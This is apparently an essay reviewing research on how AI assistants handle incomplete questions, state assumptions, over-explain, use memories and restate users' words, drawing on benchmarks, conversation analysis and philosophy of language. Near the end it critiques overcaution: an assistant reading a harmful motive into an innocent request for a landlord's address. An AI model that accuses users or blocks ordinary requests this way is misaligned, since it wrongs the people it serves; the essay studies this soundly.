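The study began by looking at what people actually leave out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work, and reworded any question that didn't get a satisfactory answer. This produced 176 pairs in which the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of pairs. It lacked a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison, in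 33%. In about a fifth of the pairs, it lacked more than one of these.

Wen and colleagues then created 1,922 incomplete questions by having a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. To test whether the rewriting looked natural, they applied it to the researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the edited questions from the researchers' own first attempts. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

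Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete questions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, which are fairly small models trained for research, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. Another model scored every answer against what the complete question had asked for. Wen and colleagues also sorted the responses into three classes. "Ask" means that the agent asked the user for clarification, "Assume" that it acknowledged the gap and answered on a stated assumption, and "Unaware" that it answered without showing that it had noticed the gap. The table gives the results when all three kinds of information, or as many as the complete question contained, were missing or obscured.

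| Agent and benchmark | Score, complete question | Score, incomplete question | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
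| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered scores significantly in most cases. Removing preferences lowered them less, although few of the ResearchQA questions contained any.

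The share of cited sources that supported the claims attached to them didn't change significantly, so a user who checked the references would not have noticed the problem. One question was about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question omitted the operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A first line saying "I've taken this to be about bleeding in the lungs" would have exposed the mistake.

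Yet stating an assumption was associated with worse results. Wen and colleagues compared the quality lost in Assume and Unaware runs under four conditions: scope missing, terms obscured, preferences missing, and everything missing together. The Assume runs lost more in three of the four. The researchers suggest that the agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious, and not mentioned gaps they could fill by guessing. For example, when the researchers removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug, DR Tulu covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

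An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 20 of 100 incomplete questions are hard and 80 are easy, and any agent loses 40 points on each hard question and 10 on each easy one, whether or not it states an assumption. If it states one for ten of the hard questions and five of the easy ones, it loses an average of 30 points on those 15 questions and 13.5 on the rest, so stating assumptions looks harmful even though it had no effect on the score.

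Differences between the benchmarks probably add to the distortion. When everything was missing, DR Tulu stated assumptions about four times as often on DeepResearch Bench as on the other two benchmarks, so the pooled Assume and Unaware runs contain different mixtures of questions. A fairer test would have an agent answer the same question with and without stating its assumption.

The scoring also leaves out the main reason for stating assumptions, which is to let the user correct them. The user never got to read the statement and reply, so an agent that guessed wrong and said it was guessing scored no better than one that guessed wrong without saying so. The result is good evidence that stating an assumption doesn't fix an answer by itself, but it provides little evidence about how useful the statement would be to someone who could correct it.

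An agent has to notice an assumption before it can state it. When scope was missing, a smaller share of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and a larger share appeared nowhere in the question, the earlier searches or the documents they had found. The models presumably drew these latter terms from their training. Wen and colleagues suggest using the share of such terms as a sign that information is missing. An agent could also check them for assumptions to report. If it has searched for "lungs" and the user never mentioned lungs, it should say so.

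### Assumptions that users can edit

Some designers let people edit an assumption directly instead of writing a reply about it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) introduces two such tools. Stepwise showed assumptions and code for one step of an analysis at a time. Phasewise showed all the assumptions first, then a plan, then the code. Eighteen people tried both tools and an ordinary chat tool that displayed assumptions but didn't let people edit them directly.

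The tasks contained assumptions that were easy to miss. When someone asked for Nivea's five best-rated products, the AI overlooked products listed under Nivea's sub-brands. It still returned a plausible list of five, so the person had to inspect the assumptions, the code or the data to find the mistake.

Participants felt more in control with the editable tools and found it easier to check and correct the AI. One said that with the fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But the tools made no significant difference to how well or how quickly people worked. The average task took 543 seconds with chat, 588 with Stepwise and 658 with Phasewise. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished when mistakes remained (13 with chat, ten with Phasewise and eight with Stepwise). That trend favours editable assumptions, but it could easily be chance. The researchers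 also gave hints to anyone who had missed a mistake, so nearly everyone eventually succeeded, which left little room for success rates to differ.

When users changed an early assumption, the tool regenerated everything after it and discarded their later corrections, so some participants avoided such edits. If the tenant corrects one assumption, a chat assistant can cause the same problem by rewriting the whole letter, including the parts she had already approved.

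### Why assistants over-explain

Under Grice's two maxims of quantity, speakers should say as much as the conversation needs, and no more. Over-explaining, or spelling out what the user already knows or has no use for, breaks the second maxim. Grice wondered whether that maxim was necessary, since saying too much might only waste time, but he also noted that hearers may look for a point in the extra information. If an assistant tells the tenant "I haven't changed the amount he owes you", she may start to wonder what was wrong with the amount.

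The amount of excess text varies widely between models. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a very short answer, and counted the characters beyond that answer. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 added Jupiter's diameter and other facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the least excess text, at about 23 extra characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models tended to write more, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

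Sixty of the prompts were unclear or nearly empty, such as "help" or "fix this", and called for a brief question or acknowledgement. GPT-5.2 typically exceeded the ideal reply by 190 characters and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 18. Borisov and colleagues think that many models offer generic help instead of asking what is missing. But their measure can't distinguish generic help from a longer question that offers the user some options, and it would also count a stated assumption as excess. A model trained only to do well on this measure might stop stating its assumptions.

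Training on ratings is a likely cause of long answers, since people often rate them higher. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences between pairs of answers from 87 ChatGPT users. More headings and greater length were the strongest of the twelve features its model used to predict which answer a user preferred. Length can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in an experiment that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

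Models that rate other models' answers don't all prefer longer ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had models compare answers with expanded versions that were no better. Three of the judging models leaned towards the longer version, while Claude leaned slightly towards the original. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training, on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the longer one and 50% when it was the shorter one. The other four did better when the correct solution was shorter. Developers therefore can't assume that their rating model favours length, and a blanket penalty for long answers could make some rating models worse.

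### What long answers cost the reader

Long answers can make mistakes harder to catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged answers of different lengths, some of them wrong. They had an estimated 54% chance of judging a wrong answer correctly if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Short answers presumably give readers too little to check, and long ones make the flaw harder to find. The length of a note about assumptions may matter in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

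Among students using an AI tutor, each additional 100 words in the tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding, according to *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026). The tutor may have written more for students who were already lost, so length may not have caused the lower odds. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding even after controlling for length. If that holds up, an assistant should cut general remarks before examples.

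The length of an answer alone is a poor guide to how difficult it is in everyday use. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) examined more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health. They found no fixed relationship between the length of answers and how often users repeated a request or asked what an answer meant. The user's purpose mattered more consistently. In conversations about money, the odds that a user asked for clarification after a misunderstanding were about 2.6 times as high when the user was trying to learn something, and about a quarter lower when looking up a simple fact.

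How much explanation helps also depends on what the reader knows. Wang and colleagues note that guidance that helps novices can become useless or even harmful for people who know the subject, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues, who named the effect in *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), had earlier found that trainee electricians at first learned better from wiring diagrams with explanations built in, but did better with the diagrams alone as they gained experience. An expert can't simply ignore an explanation, because she has to read it to learn that it contains nothing new.

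Suppose the assistant turns the tenant's message into a letter before claim, the usual step before suing. She may need the term explained. A solicitor would find the explanation tiresome but would still need to know that the assistant chose this kind of letter, so for an expert the assistant can skip the explanation and just state the assumption. Often it can't tell which kind of reader it has. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a request for code, where a model without further guidance can't tell whether the user wants a detailed explanation or only code that runs. OpenAI's solution is a default that context can override. If the tenant writes "letter before claim" herself, for instance, the assistant can leave out the definition.

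### Remembered preferences and inferred traits

An assistant with memory makes further assumptions, because it has to decide whether something the user once said applies to the current request. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose participants also preferred longer answers, tested whether using memories improves answers. Participants had ChatGPT compile a profile of them and a list of questions they had recently asked it. They then compared pairs of answers to those questions, one written with relevant memories and one without. The instructions for using the memories had three levels of strength.

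| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Preferences depended heavily on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 60% to 31%. Answers did better when the memories were relevant and the evidence justified the personal assumptions, and worse when they relied on assumptions about the user that went beyond what the question established. The study selected questions where memories had substantially changed the answer, so its figures don't describe ordinary use. It also didn't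 test whether people like an assistant to say which memory it has used.

Among pairs with a clear preference, users chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while two automatic raters chose it more often, GPT-5.2 67% of the time and the reward model Skywork 81%. Developers who train on such automatic ratings may therefore teach assistants to bring up personal details that people would rather not see.

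In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 questions to test for what they call over-personalisation, which includes bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth, and giving much the same personal answer to different questions. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%. Some drop was inevitable, because a model without memories has no personal details to bring up. The models are also old by now. It is more telling that memory systems returned personal details even for unrelated questions, and that the elaborate systems usually did worse than simple retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, the system that was best at recalling facts about the user was among the worst for over-personalisation.

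Two papers report partial remedies. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Their best version reduced leakage of details between areas by 8.8% on average across seven models. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's interpretation of what the user wants. They had the model reason about whether a memory was relevant to the request before using it, much as Grice's hearer works out why a speaker has mentioned something. This resolved 80% of the bad cases they had seen in a commercial assistant.

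When a memory has affected the answer, the assistant can decide whether to mention it using the same conditions as for other assumptions. Suppose the tenant said months ago that she wanted her emails to sound friendly. She may not want that for a landlord who has kept her deposit, and she may not notice that the letter has become softer. The assistant can give her a chance to object by saying, "I kept the tone friendly because you've asked for friendly emails before, but I can make it firmer." If it has used only her name from memory, it doesn't need to say so, because she can see that for herself. If it remembers her job and the job is irrelevant to the letter, it should neither use nor mention that memory.

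Inferred traits need more care, because the user never stated them. If the assistant writes "Since you tend to avoid conflict, I softened the letter", it judges the tenant's character when she only asked for an edit. If the inference affects only this letter, "I softened the second paragraph" is enough, and she can reverse the change without discussing her personality. If the assistant will keep softening her messages, she needs to know about the inference itself. Describing the behaviour is less intrusive than labelling her, such as "I've been making your messages gentler. Should I stop?" If an inference is too intrusive to mention, the assistant probably shouldn't act on it, because the user can't correct what she doesn't know about.

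The assistant can be open with the tenant about a memory and still keep it out of the letter, as with the pregnancy in OpenAI's restaurant example. When she corrects an assumption, the assistant has to update the stored memory as well as the letter. Otherwise she will have to correct the same assumption next time.

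## How a restatement can change what was meant

A restatement that tells the user anything new has to use words she didn't choose, and those words may change her meaning. The change is a distortion if she would reject it, or would accept it only because the assistant suggested it. Suppose a tenant writes that she'd like her deposit back soon, and the assistant replies, "You want it back within 14 days." She may say yes because 14 days sounds reasonable, even though she had no deadline in mind and would also have agreed to 21 days.

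Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk line by line, have examined restatements since the 1970s. Much of their material comes from psychotherapy, where a therapist repeatedly rephrases what a client says.

### Formulations in interviews and therapy

Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, studied formulations, their term for turns in which one speaker sums up what another has just said or draws out what seems to follow from it. A formulation preserves part of the original, deletes other parts and transforms what remains.

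*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) reprints an example from an interview about trade unions. The interviewer asks whether the interviewee would take similar action again. He answers that "we" have never hesitated to act where someone is abusing freedom. The interviewer concludes that there might be another occasion on which he will "use the law against unions". This restatement preserves the interviewee's readiness to act but deletes his condition about freedom, and it turns an unnamed action against an unnamed target into legal action against unions. The interviewee objects that he would act against any organization that had become too powerful and was abusing its responsibilities.

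He had to object if he didn't want the new version to stand as his own, because speakers expect others to agree with a formulation, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Charles Antaki gives a less clear-cut case in his chapter of a 2008 collection on psychotherapy edited by Peräkylä and others. A client whose relationship has ended says that this time his reaction was less "poor me" and more "sort of like anger". The therapist replies, "So you don't feel rejected." That didn't follow from what the client said, since people can feel angry and rejected at once. After a second's silence and a cough, the client accepts about half of it, saying no, not badly, and then adding that he did at first.

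Therapists often begin a restatement with "so" or "what you're saying is". Antaki and colleagues argue that these openings make the restatement look like a neutral paraphrase, although the therapist has shaped it for her own purposes. This may happen even when therapists try to be non-directive. *On the use of formulations in person-centred, solution-focused short-term psychotherapy*, a study of such therapists, cites earlier findings that they still influence their clients in subtle ways, for example through active listening.

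Formulations beginning with "so" seem to be fairly rare in telephone calls between friends. They are common when one speaker has a job to do, such as a radio host who needs a caller to say something arguable. An AI assistant also has a job to do. It needs a task it can carry out, and a user's account of her troubles often isn't one yet. The comparison is limited because analysts choose extracts to show how a practice works, not how often it goes wrong. One count does suggest that therapists transform what patients say more often than they echo it. *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy* found 147 formulations in its recordings and only 45 cases of mirroring, in which the therapist stays closer to the patient's own words.

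### Precision and hedges

The deadline in the opening example makes a vague term precise. "Soon" has no sharp boundary, so a payment on day 16 might well count, but "within 14 days" excludes it. Anyone who wants the money within 14 days wants it soon, but someone who wants it soon may not insist on 14 days. If the assistant writes "within 14 days" into the letter and the landlord pays on day 16, he has missed a deadline that the tenant never set. If he hasn't paid by the deadline, she must either act on it or look as though she didn't mean it.

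Dropping a hedge can turn a suspicion into an accusation. The tenant writes, "I think the agent may have told him I'd leave the carpets." The assistant restates this as "The agent told him you'd leave the carpets." Her sentence could be true even if the agent had said nothing, but the restatement would then be false, so she now has to prove something she only suspected.

An assistant can also replace a hedged statement with a stronger one. "I'm not happy with how he handled this" might become "You're angry about how he handled this." Strictly, someone who isn't happy may be indifferent, though most listeners will hear a complaint. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2026) reports experiments on phrases such as "not happy" and "not sad". When a speaker regularly exploited loopholes, people interpreted the two kinds of phrase differently. The effects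 predicted by rival explanations, including one based on politeness, did not appear. The results suggest that speakers use "not happy" so that they can plausibly deny the negative meaning, and a restatement with "angry" or "unhappy" removes that deniability.

Adding a hedge also distorts what the user meant, although it sounds considerate. If the tenant writes "he owes me £900" and the assistant answers "you feel that he owes you £900", it has replaced a claim about a debt with a claim about her feelings, which could be true even if he owed her nothing.

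### Purposes and reasons

Users often want several things at once. Suppose the tenant writes, "I want my money back, and I don't want him doing this to the next person," and the assistant restates this as "You want your deposit back." This is true, but it leaves out one of her two goals. If the landlord then offers the full sum on the condition that she never mentions the matter again, an assistant working from the restatement would advise her to accept.

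Antaki and colleagues describe a client whose account lost material when her therapist restated it. She was explaining her trouble with sleeping. A nurse had told her that her pills were slightly stimulating and that she shouldn't take them after six, but her doctor had told her they weren't stimulants. The therapist was practising cognitive behavioural therapy, which begins with an agreed list of problems, and proposed listing "no bedtime routine" and "sleep" as two separate problems. The client agreed. Both items may have been accurate, but the list left out the conflicting advice.

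A restatement can also supply a reason the user never gave. The tenant writes, "Take out the part about the damp," and the assistant replies, "You'd like to remove the part about the damp because it weakens your case." But she may want it out because a neighbour told her about the damp in confidence. If so, the assistant, working from the wrong reason, may cut other points that look weak but that she wanted to keep, and leave in another remark that reveals the neighbour as the source.

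Another of the therapy clients had said that he didn't know why his hallucinations happened. The therapist asked whether he was saying it was "the argument with yer Dad", which he had evidently mentioned before. "Yeah, I would think so," he answered. He had reported an argument and a hallucination, and the therapist suggested that one caused the other. She may have been right, but his answer is weak evidence that he already believed this, since he had said moments earlier that he had no explanation.

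### Musings taken as requests

A tenant with a claim against her landlord writes, "Maybe I should just let it go," and the assistant replies, "You'd like to drop your claim." Both sentences are about giving up the claim, but they differ in force, which is what a speaker does with the content, such as asserting it, asking about it, requesting it or wondering about it. The tenant was thinking aloud, and the assistant restated her message as a wish. In a chat this mistake wastes a few seconds, but an agent with access to her email might write to the landlord and withdraw the claim.

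An assistant can't avoid this by taking sentences literally, because "could you take out the last line?" is worded as a question but meant as a request. The user's next message is often better evidence of what they meant than the grammar is. If the tenant follows her musing with "and change 'regards' to 'yours faithfully'", she is still planning to send the letter.

Predictions are easy to mistake for wishes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common division of mental states into the belief-like, such as expecting and suspecting, and the desire-like, such as wanting and hoping. Suppose the tenant says, "I expect I'll end up with half," which is belief-like. If the assistant restates it as "you'd settle for half", it attributes to her a willingness she never expressed, which could lose her the other half in a negotiation.

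### Terms the user would not accept

We can usually swap two names for the same thing without making a true sentence false. If Superman is strong, so is Clark Kent, because they are the same man. The swap fails when the sentence is about what somebody believes. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong, but she doesn't believe that her colleague Clark Kent is strong, because she doesn't know that he is Superman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses this example to explain a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege posed in 1892.

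Frege's answer was that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the man, and the sense is a way of presenting him. In "Lois believes that Superman is strong", Frege held, the name refers to its sense, so the sentence reports how Lois thinks of the man as well as which man she is thinking of. "Clark Kent" has a different sense, so substituting it turns a true report into a false one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* notes that philosophers still disagree about how to explain such failures, or whether they are failures at all. Some hold that the swapped report is true but misleading. Even if they are right, users object to misleading restatements as well as false ones.

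A restatement can distort a desire in the same way. Suppose the tenant writes, "I want the owner of the letting agency to hear how my landlord has behaved," without knowing that her landlord owns the agency. The restatement "You want your landlord to hear how he has behaved" refers to the right man but misstates her wish, which is for someone above him to step in.

A user can also reject a term when she knows exactly what it refers to. Suppose she told her landlord she'd left on Friday, though her last boxes went on Sunday, and she asks for help explaining why she said that. The assistant might write, "You want to explain your lie about the date." She would accept the facts but reject the word "lie", because it implies that she meant to deceive him. "The wrong date you gave him" would refer to the same statement without accusing her of deceit.

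An assistant doesn't have to repeat every word the user chose. People often report each other's beliefs in words of their own choosing. Someone can point at Clark Kent and say "Lois thinks he's strong" without suggesting that she thinks of him as the man in glasses. If the tenant calls the subject line "the bit at the top", the assistant can call it the subject line, because the term only has to identify that part of the email. The assistant should be more careful with her words for people, what they did and why they did it.

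### Hints and deniability

The tenant's draft to her landlord ends, "I'd rather not have to take this any further." An assistant might restate this as "You are threatening legal action." This leaves out her wish to avoid a dispute and the condition that she might go further only if he didn't pay. It also narrows "further" to legal action, when she could have meant a complaint to the agency, and turns her hint into an open threat.

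That last change may seem trivial if the landlord was certain to understand the hint. Earlier theories explained hints as a way for people to cooperate, either by exchanging information or by protecting each other's dignity. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, argue that most conversation mixes cooperation with conflict, and that hints are useful because of the conflict. Their theory has three parts.

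The first part is about deniability where a mistake has a tangible price. A driver whom the police have stopped for running a red light doesn't know whether the officer is honest. If he says nothing, he gets a ticket. If he openly offers $50, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he says "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here", a corrupt officer can accept, while an honest one can't prove anything and just writes the ticket. With q for the share of honest officers, the expected cost of each choice is:

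silence = ticket

open offer = q × arrest + (1 − q) × bribe

hint = q × ticket + (1 − q) × bribe

Suppose the ticket costs $200, an arrest costs the driver $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. His average cost is then $200 if he stays silent, $2,525 if he makes an open offer, and $125 if he hints.

The result depends on corrupt and honest officers reacting differently. In a simpler version of the model, both are equally likely to act on a given remark, and that likelihood rises in proportion to how direct the remark is. The cost of a hint is then between the costs of silence and an open offer, so hinting is never the best choice. In the fuller model, a corrupt officer acts on vaguer remarks than an honest one does. Pinker and colleagues explain that innocent drivers make the same remarks, and an honest officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest.

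The tenant is in a similar position. One landlord will pay once he realises that she may go further. Another would take an open threat as an insult and pass the letter to his solicitor. Her hint works on the first without giving the second a threat to react to, because all she has openly said is that she wants to avoid trouble.

The second part of the theory covers cases where no one risks a fine or arrest. A diner without a reservation may slip the head waiter some money and say only that he hopes there has been a cancellation. An open bribe would treat the waiter as someone who sells tables, which would embarrass them both if the waiter sees himself as the person in charge of them. If the diner only hints and the waiter refuses, their usual relationship stays in place. The tenant may also want to protect her relationship with her landlord, because she needs a reference or simply wants to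 finish the matter on civil terms.

Often, though, both people know what a hint means, and the third part of the theory explains why the hint still differs from a statement. Harry asks Sally whether she would like to come up and see his etchings, and she declines. Each knows that she has turned down a sexual invitation. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the invitation, and Harry may wonder whether Sally thinks he missed the refusal. If he had asked her outright for sex, he would know that she knew, she would know that he knew that, and so on without end. Pinker and colleagues call this common knowledge. They argue that people can carry on as friends while each privately knows about the invitation, but not once it is common knowledge.

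They add that people treat an open statement as certain and even the most transparent hint as slightly less than certain, so a speaker who hints gets the benefit of the doubt. They write that the deniability "doesn't have to be plausible, only possible". They also point out that an open statement means the same to someone who hears about it later. If the landlord forwards the tenant's email to his brother, her actual words express only a preference, whereas the brother would understand "I will sue you" without any context.

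The 2008 paper makes predictions from its theory but does not test them. Lee and Pinker later developed the theory, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, into an account of a strategic speaker who seeks deniability when unsure whether the hearer is friendly or hostile. Experiments by Gotzner and Scontras also support a role for deniability, but they concern negated adjectives, not threats. *Communication and deniability*, a study of how people react to denials, points out that some denials are far more credible than others. The tenant's denial would probably not be very credible, but according to the third part of the theory, her hint would still be worth keeping.

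The harm a restatement does depends on where it appears. Suppose a user is writing a letter to her landlord, and the assistant restates her last sentence as a threat to sue. If the restatement is in the letter, the landlord reads the threat and she can't take it back. If it is only in the chat, he never sees it, but the assistant may write every later draft as though she had decided to sue. If she was only tired of arguing, she now has to deny making a threat. The assistant could instead write, "He may read your last sentence as a warning. I've left it as you wrote it." This tells her the likely effect on the landlord without deciding what she meant.

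### A test with three parts

To check a restatement for distortion, we can ask three questions about it:

1. Does each version entail the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false?
2. Is the force the same?
3. Would the user assert the new version without prompting?

For a request or a musing, the first question applies to the content with the force set aside.

| The user's words | Restatement | Each entails the other? | Same force? | Would she say it unprompted? |
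|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like it back soon" | "You want it back within 14 days" | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| "Maybe I should drop the claim" | "You want to drop the claim" | Yes | No | No |
| "He has answered some of my emails" | "He has answered some of your emails, perhaps all of them" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I'd rather not have to take this any further" | "You are threatening legal action" | No | No | No |

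The sentence about emails shows why entailment isn't enough. In logic, "some" is compatible with "all", so the two versions are true in exactly the same circumstances. But "some" normally carries the implicature "not all", as *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* notes. The tenant was complaining that the landlord had ignored her, and the restatement loses that complaint.

A restatement that adds to or removes from what the user said isn't necessarily bad, because an informative restatement has to go beyond the user's words. But the user needs to see what the assistant changed. A change does the most damage when the assistant presents its own addition as something the user said.

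The third part is the hardest for an assistant to apply, because it has to guess. Saul Kripke's disquotation principle gives some guidance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Someone who says yes to a long summary just to get on with the job has not accepted it reflectively. The word "unprompted" sets a stricter standard than Kripke's, and is sometimes too strict. If the tenant didn't know the term "letter before claim", she would never say it unprompted, but she might recognise it at once as what she wanted.

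### When explicit wording helps

Users are sometimes vague because they are confused about what they want. If the tenant writes "I want him to take responsibility", she may not have decided whether she wants money, an apology or an admission that he was wrong. Restating this as "you want him to pay and to admit that the deductions were unfair" might help her realize that she doesn't care about the admission. Making the point explicit is justified here because she has to decide before anyone can write the letter, but not when she is vague on purpose, such as when she writes "soon" to let the landlord pay without losing face.

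Tactful wording can also fail to get an answer. Antaki and colleagues describe a therapist who needed to know whether a client was on a psychiatric ward by court order. She had been avoiding directly mentioning a violent incident he had described earlier, and eventually asked whether he was there because he hit "this person who had y'at court". He replied that this was a different man, which didn't tell her whether there was a court order. Antaki and colleagues can't tell whether he misunderstood her or dodged the question, but her wording allowed him to do either. An assistant that asks the tenant about "possible next steps" may likewise get an answer about posting the letter when it needed to know whether she was prepared to sue.

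Restating a request explicitly can expose a conflict that the user would like to resolve. Suppose the tenant wants the letter to sound final and also to ask for a reference. If the assistant says, "You want to warn him that you'll make a claim, and to ask him for a reference in the same letter", she might decide to send two letters or get the reference first. This defence of restatement works if she has both aims and they really conflict, but not if the assistant created the conflict by overstating one of them, for example by turning her hint into a threat.

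Restating can help someone describe a problem more fully, as in a health appraisal interview that Beach and Dixson (2001) analysed in *Revealing moments*. The patient first said that she was under stress at work but that everything was going well at home. Nine times during the interview, the physician's assistant restated what she had heard. The patient went on to describe serious trouble in her marriage and family, including childhood abuse that she had never disclosed to a health professional. Several of the restatements began "from what I'm understanding", which marked them as the interviewer's version and left the patient free to correct it. Beach and Dixson think the restatements helped her to speak, but with one patient and no comparison, they can't show that she would have said less without the restatements.

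Users can also adopt a new wording as their own. Yao and Zhang (2023) recorded consultations at a clinic in China for *Treatment decision making in psychiatry*. One patient asked for a lower dose and said that she had been well for a long time. Her psychiatrist replied that she would be discouraged and disappointed if he couldn't lower the dose. She hadn't said this, but her voice had conveyed it, and she confirmed it immediately. He then lowered the dose. The restatement made an unspoken feeling explicit and helped her get what she had asked for, so it is hard to call it a distortion.

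Yao and Zhang examined 22 cases in which psychiatrists restated patients' views on treatment. In eight, doctor and patient agreed, and the restatement supported the patient's view. In the other 14 they disagreed, and the psychiatrist restated the patient's view in a way that challenged it and steered towards the psychiatrist's preferred treatment. A patient's "yes" to such a restatement is weaker evidence of what the patient thinks, because the wording already favours what the doctor wants to do.

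Endorsing a restatement can settle what a user means, but it doesn't rule out distortion. If the tenant never decided whether her last sentence was a warning, she had no definite meaning for the assistant to distort, and she may decide by reading the assistant's version. But the definition of distortion includes meanings that people accept only because someone put them forward. The test is whether she would also have agreed to the opposite wording. If she would have accepted "you're tired of arguing and want this to be over" as well, her yes to "you're warning him" shows only that she is agreeable. If she would have rejected one and kept the other, the wording she kept has become hers. When her meaning is unsettled, the assistant can show her both versions and let her choose.

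### Harmful purposes read into innocent requests

Explicitness is hardest to defend when the assistant attributes a harmful purpose to the user. Suppose the tenant asks, "How do I find out where my landlord lives?" and the assistant replies, "You want to confront him at home." She wanted an address for the court papers. The restatement adds a motive, uses a description she would reject, and accuses her of intending harm.

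The honest officer in the bribery model has to allow for this. If he arrested everyone who asked about settling the matter on the spot, he would also arrest drivers who simply wanted to know whether they could pay the fine there. How often he would be wrong depends on how many drivers of each kind make the remark. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 people in dispute with a landlord means him harm, that 90% of these would ask for his address, and that 10% of the others would ask too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who asks means harm is:

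0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.009

The question raises the probability of harm about ninefold, but an assistant that voiced the suspicion every time would still accuse more than 110 innocent people for each guilty one.

Even a small chance of severe harm can justify caution, but the assistant can be cautious without describing the user's motives. It could reply, "I'll assume you need an address for legal papers," and explain how tenants get one through official channels. Someone with worse intentions would get only the same limited help. If the assistant has to refuse, it can describe the risk of the information ("people could use this to harass him") rather than her purpose, so that she has no accusation to deny. Naming a harmful purpose is a fair restatement when the user has stated it herself, for example by writing that she wants to frighten him on his doorstep.

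An officer may face consequences for a false arrest, whereas a wrong accusation by an assistant mainly harms the user. An open accusation also makes the assistant's suspicion common knowledge, so the tenant can no longer treat its caution as routine. Even "you are threatening legal action" can have a little of this effect. Telling someone who owes you money that you may sue is ordinary and lawful, but "threatening" makes it sound like something she ought to defend.

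## Measured changes of meaning when models rewrite people's words

Invented letters and recorded conversations can show how new wording changes what someone meant, but not how often. Researchers have begun to measure this when a model's version replaces the person's own, as when an assistant shortens the tenant's letter and she sends the result.

### Essays written and revised with models

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave a random 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and the other 45 wrote alone. About half of the 55 were heavy users, who had the model write much of the essay. The rest ignored it or used it mainly for information and advice. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that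 it doesn't, or was neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

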